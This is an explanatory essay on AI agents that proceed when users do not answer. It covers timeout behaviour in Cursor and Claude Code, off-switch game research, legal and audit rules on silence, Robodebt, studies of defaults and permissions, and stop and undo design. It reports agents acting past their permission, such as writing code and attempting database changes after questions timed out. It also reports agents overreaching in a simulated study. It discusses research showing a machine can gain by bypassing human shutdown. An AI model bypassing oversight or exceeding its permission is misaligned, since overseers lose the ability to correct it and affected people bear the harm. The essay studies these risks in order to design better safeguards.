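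The timeout rule determines what happens to the current action. The message the agent receives affects what it does afterwards. Cursor's experience shows how a wrong message can mislead the agent in both directions.

Cursor has a Plan mode for discussing changes and an Agent mode for making them. In *Switch Timer is useless*, a user reports telling the agent to carry out a plan but not clicking to approve the switch to Agent mode. When the request expired, the agent was told that the user had rejected the switch and that it should not try again. It stayed in Plan mode and could not edit code.

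In *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, a user asked for a plan first and then turned to other work. Again, the request to enter Plan mode expired, and the agent reported that the user had rejected it. The false rejection removed a precaution the user had asked for, so rejecting a request when it times out is not always the cautious rule. If the request is to start planning, back up a database or stop a process, rejecting it may be the more dangerous choice.

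Cursor's questions produced the opposite mistake. When a question went unanswered, the agent could receive a message that looked exactly like the user's decision to skip it, with an instruction to continue. *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay* describes a test in which a user left eight questions open and the false skips arrived after anywhere from 18 minutes to more than three hours. It also reports an earlier false skip that arrived in about 44 seconds and another that came while the user was typing an answer. Cursor's staff traced the problem to dropped connections, so the delays were not deadlines that a designer had chosen.

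A timed-out question could have effects outside the conversation. In *While planning, agent questions timing out resulted in agent writing code*, a user reported that the agent built the plan after its questions timed out, and tried to make the plan's database changes. In *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, Cursor told another user in June 2026 that it had removed the automatic skip, but that user reproduced the skip in three tests. Cursor says that from version 3.10 the agent keeps waiting if the connection drops, and it decided that this made a separate timeout message unnecessary. Such a message would still be useful if another fault closed a question without an answer.

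"No answer" is the accurate message in all these cases. An agent told "approved" may treat the approval as covering the next step too, and one told "rejected" may abandon work the person wants. An agent told "no answer" can continue with work that doesn't depend on the question, ask again later, or contact someone else. The message should also state whether the system displayed the question, for how long, and that the agent has gained no new permission.

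An accurate message doesn't make the timeout rule safe, however. According to nocode.tech, Claude Code's July message correctly told the model that no one had responded, but then added, "Proceed using your best judgment based on the context so far." In Tsukuboshi's description of the later setting, the program instead adopts whichever option was already selected, so a highlighted suggestion looks like an answer. Whatever the wording, ordinary code should block any action that still needs permission, because a model may misread the message.

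The same mistake can appear in records. Cloudflare's sample audit table accepts only "approved" or "rejected" as a decision. Temporal instead ends an unanswered request with a separate timeout result, so a later reader can see that nobody decided.

### The off-switch game

A well-known model in AI safety treats silence as valuable information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) introduced the model to study when a machine has reason to let a person switch it off. A robot is considering an action whose value to the human, U, is uncertain. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either switch it off or let it go ahead. This last option has the structure of default-to-proceed.

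Acting immediately is worth the average value of U, written E[U], and switching off is worth 0. Suppose the human knows U and stops the robot exactly when U is negative. Waiting is then worth:

E[max(U, 0)]

The expression max(U, 0) equals U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. It is never smaller than U or 0, so waiting is never worse than the other two choices. Waiting is strictly better if the robot is uncertain whether U is positive or negative. If the robot is certain about U, the human's decision adds nothing. The robot's reason to accept oversight therefore depends on its uncertainty about what the human wants.

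For example, suppose 98 per cent of an agent's actions are right and worth $10 each, and 2 per cent are wrong and cost $1,000 each. The table compares the agent's choices, using the detection rates and the 1 per cent rate of mistaken objections from the Bayesian example.

| What the agent does | Average value per action |
|---|---|
| Acts immediately | −$10.20 |
| Does nothing | $0.00 |
| Waits for a perfect supervisor | $9.80 |
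| Waits for someone who stops 90% of wrong actions | $7.70 |
| Waits for someone who stops 15% of wrong actions | −$7.30 |
| Waits for someone who is at lunch | −$10.20 |

A perfect supervisor would stop any wrong action, so silence means that the action is good. If the supervisor is at lunch, however, waiting gives the same result as acting immediately. The agent in this example would do better to do nothing unless its supervisor stops more than about 51 per cent of wrong actions. The game's favourable result depends on a person who pays attention, recognises U and acts on it. An agent that takes this for granted will greatly overestimate how strongly an unanswered notice suggests that the action is good.

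Researchers have since relaxed this assumption. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows the human to make any pattern of mistakes and the robot to hold any beliefs, and shows that five statistics are enough to determine the robot's choice. The earlier work assumed particular mathematical forms for both, which the 2017 paper describes as typically unrealistic. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, model a human with limited rationality who sends messages to the machine, and examine what happens when messages are costly. This matters for interpreting silence because a person may see a $10 mistake and reasonably decide that reporting it isn't worth five minutes.

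### When the person sees less than the machine

Silence can also mislead when the person is fully attentive. The agent might know that the earlier clean-up command will delete datasets, but mention only build files in its notice. The programmer would then say nothing whether or not the datasets were there, so silence is no evidence about them. In the Bayesian formula, the detection rate for this error is zero.

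Garber and colleagues studied this problem in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), in which the human and the machine may each know things the other doesn't. They found that the machine can sometimes do better by avoiding shutdown, even when the human is perfectly rational and shares its goals. For instance, the human might stop a useful action because of an alarming warning that the machine knows is false, which gives the machine a reason to bypass the human.

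Garber and colleagues found that letting the human and the machine communicate never lowers the best result they can achieve together, but that limited communication can make the machine defer to the human less. A more informative notice is therefore worth having, though it won't necessarily give an agent more reason to wait. In their model, however, the machine shares the human's goals. An agent that is wrong about those goals could use the same reasoning to justify a harmful action.

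*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the problem to a long series of decisions. At each step, the AI chooses whether to act by itself or ask, while the human chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. The original off-switch game is a special case with one decision, where oversight can only allow the proposed action or turn the machine off, and the game then ends. In the larger game, the AI is willing to accept oversight because of the rewards it has learned, rather than because of built-in uncertainty about what the human wants.

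According to the paper, an AI that gains by acting more independently can't make the human worse off if, roughly, the two have suitably linked interests. The result is useful for designing rewards, but it would not protect a customer whose data an agent leaks while earning its reward for a finished task. "Trust" in the paper's game is a choice that the human makes. Someone who never saw the notice has made no choice, so the paper's analysis does not cover a system that records their silence as trust.

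### Rules on silence in law, auditing and open-source projects

Contract law had to decide what silence means long before AI agents existed. Its general rule is that silence doesn't count as accepting an offer. In the English case *Felthouse v Bindley* (1862), a man wrote to his nephew that he would consider the nephew's horse his own, at a stated price, if he heard nothing more. The nephew didn't reply, and the court found no contract. Without this rule, anyone could impose a duty to reply just by sending a letter.

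The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981) lists some exceptions in which silence can count as acceptance, all of which rely on facts beyond the silence itself. Silence can count when one side has invited the other to accept by staying silent and the other intends to accept. It can also count when earlier dealings make it reasonable to expect a person to object if they do not accept, or when a person takes the benefit of services they could have refused and knew were not free.

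The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is stricter about consent to the use of personal data. It requires a clear affirmative act, and its recitals exclude silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity. Letting a countdown run out therefore doesn't count as consent. The GDPR permits some uses of data on grounds other than consent, so not every automated step needs a "yes".

Auditors use silence as evidence, but cautiously. In a negative confirmation, an auditor writes to a company's customers and asks them to reply only if the balance in the letter is wrong. International Standard on Auditing 505 treats this as weaker evidence than a request that asks for a reply either way. Auditors may rely on it alone only if they judge the risk of serious misstatement to be low and have evidence that the company's controls work. They must also be checking a large number of small, similar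 accounts, expect very few errors, and know of no reason recipients would ignore the letter.

The standard also warns that people are more likely to object to an error that hurts them than to one that helps them. A bank customer will probably report a missing $500 but may keep quiet about an extra $500. Users of AI agents may have the same incentive. A salesperson might correct an agent that understates their sales but let an overstatement stand.

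Open-source projects go further with a practice called lazy consensus. At the Apache Software Foundation, a contributor can announce a proposal and proceed if nobody objects, usually after at least 72 hours so that volunteers in different time zones can respond. Project members have already accepted this way of working, can read the proposed code, and can restore an earlier version if they find a problem later, but none of these protections applies to an e-mail to a customer.

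Silence can count as approval when the person has agreed to this in advance and the system has good evidence that they opened the notice. They also need enough time and knowledge to find an error, and an easy way to object. Errors should be rare, small and reversible, because some will get through. Moving old build files to a trash folder could meet these conditions if the programmer chose this arrangement and is at the screen. Permanently deleting the only copy of a dataset would not, because it can't be undone.

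### Benefit systems that treated silence as an admission

Two government systems have counted silence against the person who received a notice. In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, a computer system that looked for discrepancies in benefit claims. When MiDAS found one, it sent the claimant a questionnaire and allowed ten days for a response. If the claimant didn't answer, the system could find them guilty of fraud without a human decision.

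Silence was poor evidence of fraud because innocent claimants had many reasons not to answer. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a federal lawsuit over MiDAS, claimants alleged that the agency sent questionnaires to online accounts they no longer used. People who had found work and stopped claiming had little reason to check them. The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the computer had made alone between October 2013 and August 2015, and found that 93 per cent did not involve fraud. By then it had demanded repayments with heavy penalties and taken money from wages and tax refunds.

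Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared people's benefit records with tax office records of their annual income. When the two appeared not to match, people had to explain the difference. If they didn't respond or couldn't supply old payslips, the scheme could spread their annual income evenly over the year and calculate a debt from the result.

Suppose someone earned $26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging that income over the year's 26 fortnights gives $1,000 per fortnight, even for those in which the person earned nothing. The averaging would lead the system to treat legitimate benefits as overpayments, and the person's silence would allow that error to take effect.

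The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2017 that the early letters were unclear and omitted the dedicated helpline's number. Deanna Amato missed letters sent to an old address, and her court case led the government to concede in 2019 that her debt was unlawful. In a later class action, the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "neither fair nor legal."

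Both agencies had effectively made people prove their innocence by a deadline. A better timeout rule would have sent unanswered cases to an official, who would still have needed evidence of a debt or fraud. This would have taken staff time. The agencies instead saved money by leaving the work of finding errors to the people least able to do it.

### Few objections to Medicare Advantage denials

Low appeal rates can make a flawed process appear accurate. Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans for people on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for those aged 65 and over. The plans often require approval before they pay for treatment, and a refusal stands unless someone appeals. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reported that plans fully or partly denied 3.2 million of nearly 50 million requests in 2023. Patients and their doctors appealed only 11.7 per cent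 of the denials, but 81.7 per cent of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

Those figures imply about 374,000 appeals, of which about 306,000 succeeded. The other 2.8 million denials went unchallenged. If all of those were correct, about 10 per cent of all denials were wrong. If they would have been reversed on appeal as often as the others, the share would be about 82 per cent. The appeal figures alone can't show where in this range the true share lies.

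Appealed cases are not a random sample of denials. Doctors may appeal when they expect to win, which would make the success rate higher than it would be for the rest. But some patients with strong cases may be too ill to appeal or not know that they can. A successful appeal doesn't prove that the first decision was careless, because the doctor may have supplied missing records. To estimate the error rate, an independent reviewer would have to examine a random sample of denials that nobody appealed.

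## How default settings and opt-outs change override rates

An agent that proceeds by default has defaults at two levels. Each action goes ahead unless the user stops it, and the product stays in its starting mode unless the user changes it. A programmer who never opens the settings menu keeps that mode without having chosen it, and the mode determines how often they get a chance to override an action. Research on why people keep defaults is mostly about one-off choices, like the choice of mode. Hospital trials of automatic orders are closer to the default for each action.

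### Why people keep defaults

Changing a default takes effort, even if only a click. People may also read the default as a recommendation from whoever designed the choice, or treat it as their reference point, so moving away from it feels like giving something up. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, call these mechanisms ease, endorsement and endowment.

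Someone who installs a coding agent and finds automatic execution switched on might leave it on for three reasons. Switching it off takes some effort, even if only a keystroke or two. The user may assume that the developer considers the setting safe, and they have never used the agent any other way. A programmer who has approved commands by hand for a year is used to a different setting, so the same new default may influence them less.

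Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 datasets, covering 73,675 people, that compared opting in with opting out. People ended up with an option more often when they had to opt out to avoid it, by 0.68 standard deviations on average. For yes-or-no choices, the difference was about 27 percentage points. If 30 per cent of users would turn on automatic execution themselves, an effect of that size would mean 57 per cent use it when it is on by default.

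However, the average is a poor forecast for any one product. Of the 58 results, 46 showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no clear effect, and two showed an effect in the opposite direction. Chance could explain only 2 per cent of the variation between results.

To find out why, two trained raters judged how strongly each study's design would trigger each mechanism. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like a recommendation or the status quo. The effort of opting out made no measurable difference, but few of the studies varied it much. Real institutions vary it a great deal. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarised statement. The null result is therefore not evidence that a product can hide its opt-out without consequences.

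*The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) reports four experiments in which a default had a larger advantage when people had little time to decide, and a trivial one or none when they had longer. Programmers may therefore be more likely to accept the pre-selected answer in a pop-up about permission modes if it interrupts a task than if it appears at a quiet moment. The experiments did not involve AI agents, so a designer would have to test this.

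### Corrections for publication bias

Studies that find an effect are easier to publish than studies that find nothing, which can inflate an average. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and concluded that, if anything, the literature was missing some larger effects. Adjusting for the apparently missing effects raised their estimate from 0.68 to 0.80. They advised caution because the tests are less reliable when results vary as much as these did.

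*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) later reanalysed more than 200 publications on nudges, which are changes to the way a choice is presented. After the adjustment, the average effect fell from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04. For "structure" nudges, the category that includes defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43.

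For the category that includes defaults, the evidence was almost evenly balanced between no average effect and some effect. When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the estimated average effect rose to 0.23 and the evidence favoured an effect by about three to one. The category also includes other changes to how options are arranged, so neither result is for defaults alone.

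Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that an average near zero can hide many real effects. In the collection, 91 per cent of the observed effects were positive. The correction assumes that true effects spread evenly around their average, which implies that researchers left many negative results unpublished. But perhaps most nudges do almost nothing, a few do a lot, and hardly any backfire. The published results would look much the same in either case, so they can't show which account is right.

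Replication Index then averages only the positive effects in Maier and colleagues' model, which gives 0.26. A designer doesn't know in advance whether a new default will have a positive or negative effect, so this average is a poor guide to what to expect. Even if true effects were centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the positive ones would average 0.40. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that averages over such different studies are meaningless with or without a correction.

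Some defaults clearly have large effects, but a designer can't therefore assume that the 27-point figure applies to their own system, and has to look at similar cases instead.

### Automatic orders that clinicians could cancel

Two medical trials tested proceeding by default in real decisions about palliative care, which relieves the symptoms and stress of serious illness. Many patients who could benefit never receive it because a clinician has to think of ordering it.

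*Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Courtright, Madden and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in 11 US hospitals. Every hospital began with usual care, in which clinicians ordered a consultation if they wanted one. The hospitals then switched, in random order, to a system that automatically requested a consultation for patients aged 65 or over with advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure. Clinicians could cancel the request.

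Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, randomised 15 cancer clinics in Tennessee. Each Sunday an algorithm searched the records of patients with appointments in the coming week for those with advanced lung or digestive cancers who met its criteria. Research staff checked the charts for mistakes. In seven clinics, the clinician then received a message explaining the referral and could stop it by replying with a reason. If 48 hours passed without an objection, a nurse phoned the patient and offered a visit.

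| | Courtright and colleagues | Parikh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 24,065 | 562 |
| Received palliative care under usual care | 16.6% | 8.3% |
| Received palliative care with the default | 43.9% | 43.9% |
| Clinician cancelled | Fewer than 10% of orders | 10.5% of referrals |

The hospitals' cancellation figure comes from Raeke (2024), *A scalable strategy to increase inpatient palliative care*, published by the researchers' university. The two trials reached the same figure, 43.9 per cent, by coincidence.

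More than four in five hospital patients went without a consultation when someone had to order it, but clinicians cancelled fewer than one in ten orders when they were automatic. Clinicians with a firm view about each patient would have produced similar results under either arrangement, so for most patients they seem to have accepted the default. A low override rate when actions proceed by default is therefore poor evidence that people would have approved the same actions if asked.

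An order may not be carried out even if nobody cancels it. More than 90 per cent of the automatic hospital orders for palliative care stood, but fewer than half of the patients saw a palliative care specialist, possibly because the hospitals had too few specialists. Courtright and colleagues had deliberately left staffing to the hospitals. An AI agent could cause the same problem by sending a team more work than the team can do.

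In the cancer trial, patients provided a further check. Clinicians stopped the referral for 31 of 296 patients, and only 166 of the remaining 265 agreed to a visit. A clinician's silence authorised only a phone call to the patient, who had to agree before anything else happened. This is much safer than letting silence authorise the final step. A designer can do the same with customer refunds by letting an agent prepare them by default but requiring approval for the payment.

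Along with the default, the trial introduced a message that pointed out a suitable patient and a nurse who made the call. Clinicians in the comparison clinics had neither. Some of the increase would probably have occurred even if the message had asked for approval and the same nurse had followed up. The trial therefore supports the whole package but can't show how much of the increase came from the default alone.

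Neither trial measured how often clinicians caught wrong referrals, because nobody established which referrals were wrong. The most common reasons clinicians gave for opting patients out were that the symptoms weren't severe enough (12 cases), that something about the patient made a visit difficult (seven), and that it was too early (seven). Yet the patients they opted out did not differ meaningfully from the others in the recorded characteristics. Either the clinicians knew things that weren't in the records, or their objections were not well targeted.

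The defaults changed what clinicians and patients did more clearly than they changed how patients fared. Length of hospital stay didn't change, though more patients went on to hospice care. In the cancer trial, fewer of the patients who died had received cancer drugs in their last two weeks (6.5 against 16.1 per cent), but surveys found no improvement in quality of life.

### How Claude Code users configure their permissions

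Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users tired of the prompts could confine the agent to a sandbox, which took work to set up, or start it with a flag that disabled every prompt.

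Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that more experienced users were more likely both to turn on full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, and to interrupt it. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20 per cent of them, compared with over 40 per cent among those who had reached 750 sessions. People with around ten sessions stopped Claude in 5 per cent of turns, a turn being one stretch of work by the agent, while more experienced users did so in about 9 per cent.

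Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step and so seldom need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent run and interrupt it when something goes wrong. That may be right, but the interruption figures don't measure how many errors people catch. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent). In 17 per cent of cases Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these categories.

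A higher override rate per turn can also go with a lower rate per action. Suppose a turn contains five actions when the user approves each one and 20 when the agent runs freely (these turn lengths are invented). Interrupting 5 per cent of the short turns is then one interruption per 100 actions, while interrupting 9 per cent of the long ones is only 0.45 per 100. A team that compares override rates across modes has to use the same unit for both.

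By the summer, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written at least one standing rule allowing shell commands, according to Anthropic's August announcement. Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43 per cent had rules for programs such as Python, which can themselves run almost anything. If these are shares of all active users, as their total suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule allowed the agent to run almost any command.

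The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. 62 per cent of users had at some point turned off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks already off. A large part of a product's use can therefore happen without approval even if the product requires it by default. In the sessions that started with the checks off, the realistic alternative to an automated reviewer was no review.

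The rejection rates mentioned earlier, 3 per cent for permission prompts and 39 per cent for plans, are harder to interpret. Anthropic takes the 3 per cent rate as a sign that many people approve by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

### Why the usage figures are associations

These figures don't show how override rates would change if the default changed, because people chose their own settings. In the February data, the comparison between new and experienced users covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Any of them who had reached 750 sessions by publication, five months later, had averaged almost five a day. They were unusually heavy users and may have preferred auto-approval from the start. People who gave up on the agent because they disliked it would have done so long before reaching 750 sessions.

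Experience also changes the work people bring to agents. In requests made through Anthropic's API, 87 per cent of agent actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Approving every step is less practical in a long job, so if experienced users take on longer jobs, they might change their settings even if their trust in the agent stays the same.

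The gap between plans and permission prompts is also hard to interpret, because the two differ in more than format. A plan is longer and comes when changing direction is still easy, and people may object to it on grounds of taste as well as safety. Some may reject a plan only to ask for a revision. A permission prompt usually concerns a single command that follows from work the user has already accepted. Anthropic didn't show the same decision to some people as a plan and to others as a prompt, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the format.

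When users choose their own settings, the override rate can change even if no individual refuses more or less often. Suppose 1,000 users review each command by hand. The 200 careful ones refuse 9 per cent of prompts and the other 800 refuse 1.5 per cent, for an average of 3 per cent. The product then makes automatic execution the default, and 150 of the careful users and 100 of the others switch back to manual review. If each of them refuses as often as before, the refusal rate among people who review by hand is now 6 per cent.

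A staggered rollout like the one in Courtright and colleagues' hospitals would avoid this. The developer would switch randomly chosen accounts to the new default in successive weeks, then compare all the accounts it had switched with those it hadn't, including people in each group who changed the setting back.

### The change of default in August 2026

When Anthropic made auto mode the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans, the effect on each user depended on their existing settings, not on random assignment. Users who had never set a permission mode received a notice and moved to auto mode automatically. Those who had chosen a different default might see a one-time prompt asking whether they wanted to switch. Nothing changed for users who had pinned a default or whose administrator had set one for the team.

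People who had shown no preference switched to auto mode without having to agree, and a default should have the most effect on this group. Anthropic's announcement also explicitly recommended auto mode to them, presenting it as safer than manual review.

At first the change excluded Claude Enterprise, customers using Anthropic's API, and the services that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run. Auto mode remained opt-in for these customers to give administrators time to review it. Anthropic said it planned to make auto mode their default within about a month. On 22 October it announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps, again on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It still promised to e-mail Enterprise administrators before the change reached their organisations.

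Users can easily opt out by changing modes, with Shift+Tab in the command-line version or a menu in the desktop app. Administrators can also fix a default for everyone.

Anthropic does not seem to have published how many people switched back. An opt-out rate would also need careful interpretation, because it would combine people who leave auto mode for opposite reasons. Some may want more oversight and return to approving each command, while others may want less and turn the checks off completely to avoid being blocked.

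### When users write the rules

Users could decide in advance which kinds of action need their approval, instead of choosing one mode for everything. Yan tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) with the 113 people mentioned earlier, none of whom worked in software. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of e-mail, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks they had given it and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

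One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model had already reviewed the actions, allowing eight and passing the other ten to the participant. A third group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data.

| | Approved each action | Automated review | Wrote own rules |
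|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After correction for multiple comparisons, they still differed significantly from people who approved each action, but not from automated review. Yan recruited extra people for the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, which could have biased the result. But the gap between rule-writers and people who approved each action was slightly larger among those recruited earlier.

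The automated reviewer in this experiment could not block actions by itself. It identified all seven overreach actions and referred them to participants, who approved 46 per cent, so only 54 per cent were blocked. Reducing the number of prompts from 18 to ten did not make participants refuse more.

The rules themselves stopped few overreach actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 participants chose it for all four categories. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision. These rules sent 199 of the 245 overreach actions back to participants as prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. Another 15 ran under "allow" rules, and "never" rules stopped the remaining 31.

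If these participants had refused prompts as often as the people who reviewed every action by hand, they would have blocked about 61 per cent of overreach, roughly the same as that group. The shortfall came almost entirely from what they approved during the day. Permissive people may have written "ask" rules while stricter people wrote "never", so that only the permissive ones saw prompts, but this can't explain the whole shortfall. Nineteen of the 31 rule-writers who saw a prompt about $12 travel insurance approved it, compared with 12 of the 34 people who reviewed every action. Even if the four rule-writers who saw no prompt had all refused, 54 per cent of rule-writers would have approved the insurance, against 35 per cent of the other group.

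People who have written a rule may feel that the system already protects them and look less closely at what reaches them. Yan's data can't confirm this. Participants reported high control in all three groups, so their sense of control didn't indicate how much overreach they blocked.

Participants also didn't always keep to their stated preferences when a specific request arrived. Before the simulated day, they said how they wanted the assistant to handle certain actions. In 56 cases, a participant had answered "never" to an overreach action and later saw a prompt about it, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. A "never" rule would have enforced their earlier answer. For private data, it would have blocked no necessary actions, since none of them used private data. But participants didn't know that when they wrote the rules, and "never" rules in other categories did block 11 necessary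 actions.

Whether these approvals were mistakes is debatable. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. Yan measured whether an action went beyond the request, but a person may reasonably accept help they didn't ask for. No real money or data was at risk, and the whole study took 11 minutes on average, so participants had no time to regret a rule and revise it. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that writing rules by itself improves protection, but it is weaker evidence about what experienced users would do with finer rules over several months.

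### Designing the opt-out

Opting out of a whole mode is simple but imprecise. Opting out by category is more useful if the system categorises actions correctly. In a separate test, Yan had a language model classify the tools an agent can use, then simulated a "never" rule for each category. The rules failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools that belonged to the forbidden category and stopped 4 per cent of those that did not. Sending doubtful cases to a person reduced misses to 11 per cent but raised needless interruptions to 7 per cent.

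Actions that fit no category need their own rule. In the simulated day, five of the 18 actions fell outside the four categories and ran automatically. If a programmer opts out of automatic deletion, the opt-out should also cover a command that overwrites a file with an empty one, even though that isn't technically a deletion. When a system can't tell whether an opt-out covers an action, it should ask the user before proceeding.

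Yan suggests that the system propose narrower rules based on what people repeatedly approve. If someone always allows messages to one colleague, the system could offer to allow those while still asking about new recipients. But a rule based on careless approvals will make the carelessness permanent, so the system should show the user a few past actions the rule would have let through. For reversible actions, Yan also suggests replacing the prompt with a short countdown and an undo option.

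Users also need to know how long an opt-out lasts. Changing modes for the current session works for one delicate job, but the next session may start in the default again. Someone who wants to approve every command from now on needs a setting that survives restarts and updates. When Anthropic changed its default mode, it left users' pinned defaults alone and asked those who had only chosen another mode a single question. Repeating that question after every update would pressure users, particularly if it appeared while they were busy.

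When an organisation runs the agent, someone has to decide whether the administrator's or the user's choice of settings prevails. An administrator may have good reason to require approval for everyone on a team that works on live customer systems. But an administrator with that power could also force automatic execution on an employee who has to answer for the results. A reasonable arrangement is to let the organisation set a minimum level of oversight and let each user choose a stricter one. Customers and patients whose data or treatment is at stake usually have no access to the settings. Parikh and colleagues' trial gave patients a say through the nurse's phone call, and some laws give people a right to opt out, which a later section covers.

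An opt-out is less of a real choice if it makes the product much worse. Approving actions by hand takes time. Participants who approved all 18 actions in Yan's experiment needed about eight seconds for each, so 200 prompts a day would take 26 minutes at that pace. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25 per cent more pull requests (sets of code changes for others to review). But more productive teams may be more likely to adopt auto mode, so a user who opts out would not necessarily lose that much output.

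Prices can have the same effect. The automated reviewer uses extra computing for every action. Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users on its individual and Team plans for that computing on the day it announced the new default. This removed a reason to avoid auto mode, but it did not make manual approval more expensive. A developer that charged extra for manual approval, or reserved its best features for automatic execution, would give people who wanted more control a worse product.

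Opting out can also remove the safety check. A user who goes back to permission prompts relies on their own attention instead of the automated reviewer, although people caught far fewer dangerous commands than the reviewer did in Anthropic's test. Designers could keep the reviewer running for people who opt out, and also ask for their approval of the actions they care about.

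## Making stop, undo and revocation work

Opting out of default-to-proceed changes how an agent handles its next action, but it doesn't stop a command that is running or reverse a payment that has gone out. A person may need to cancel an action that hasn't started, interrupt one that is running, undo one that has finished, or revoke the permission that allowed it. Each needs its own mechanism, and a single "stop" button may provide only one of them.

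### How the four controls work

Cancelling an action depends on delaying it. The system queues the action and releases it after a set time unless someone cancels it first. Gmail's "Undo Send", for example, holds a message for up to 30 seconds, so despite its name it cancels a message that has not been sent yet. If the user clicks "cancel" just as the system releases an action, both the cancellation and the release can appear to succeed. To prevent this, the system can keep one record of the action's status and accept only the first change to it. A user who clicked too late should see "already sent", not "cancelled".

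Interrupting a running action requires reaching whatever is carrying it out, which may be a separate program on another machine. Interrupting it prevents further effects but does not undo earlier ones.

Undoing a finished action takes either a snapshot or a compensating transaction. A snapshot is a saved copy of an earlier state, such as a copy of a folder made before the agent edited it. A compensating transaction is a second action that offsets the first, such as a refund. Snapshots suit files and programs that the system controls, while changes to someone else's service usually need a compensating transaction. These transactions can be incomplete. For example, a refund returns the price of a purchase but may not return the fee.

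Revoking a standing permission makes later actions fail. The system has to remove the rule that lets the agent act and disable the credential, such as a password or access token, that makes outside services accept its requests. If it removes only the rule, any program that copied the credential can still use it.

### A stop command, step by step

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to clear out and reorganise old builds. The agent launches a subprocess, a separate program that deletes 400 files. It starts a sub-agent, a second model session with its own tools, to update links on the team's wiki. It also sends a $200 payment for extra storage. At 14:00:00 the programmer notices that the 400 files are the wrong ones and presses stop.

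A stop command first reaches the harness, the program that calls the model and carries out its requests. The harness should immediately refuse new requests, discard any that are waiting and cut off the model's reply. If it only passes "stop" to the model as a chat message, the model may not see it until the current step ends.

Refusing new requests doesn't end the subprocess. On Linux and macOS, a program can keep running after the program that launched it has exited, so the harness has to signal the subprocess and everything it launched. It can first signal them to exit, which gives them a chance to finish writing a file, and then have the operating system kill any still running a few seconds later. Some programs detach themselves, so these signals don't reach them. The harness can stop those too if it runs all the agent's commands in a container, an isolated environment that it can shut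 down as a whole.

The sub-agent has its own harness and may never receive the programmer's chat messages. The main harness needs a list of every sub-agent and a way to stop each one. Because a network fault could block a stop order, each sub-agent should also have a short lease, such as permission to continue for 30 seconds. The main harness keeps renewing the lease, and if it expires, the sub-agent's own harness stops the sub-agent.

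Once the payment company has the request, switching off the programmer's computer won't stop the payment. If the company has only reserved the money, the harness may be able to release the reservation. If the company has taken the money, the programmer needs a refund. If the connection failed before the company replied, the programmer doesn't know which of these happened. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes how retrying without checking then creates a duplicate payment, and recommends treating the outcome as unknown until the service provides evidence. Giving each payment a unique reference number lets the harness look up the payment.

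The table gives invented times for this example.

| Part of the job | What the stop command does | Last effect | What needs a second action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting requests | Discards them | None | Nothing |
| Subprocess | Ends it after three seconds | 14:00:03 | Restoring 150 deleted files |
| Sub-agent | Ends it after its current edit | 14:00:12 | Reversing six wiki edits |
| Payment | Nothing | 14:00:20, when the company takes the money | Getting a $200 refund |

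A screen that showed "stopped" at 14:00:03 would be misleading, because only the subprocess would have stopped, not the whole job. The screen should list what is still running, what has finished and what the programmer can still reverse.

### The OpenClaw inbox case

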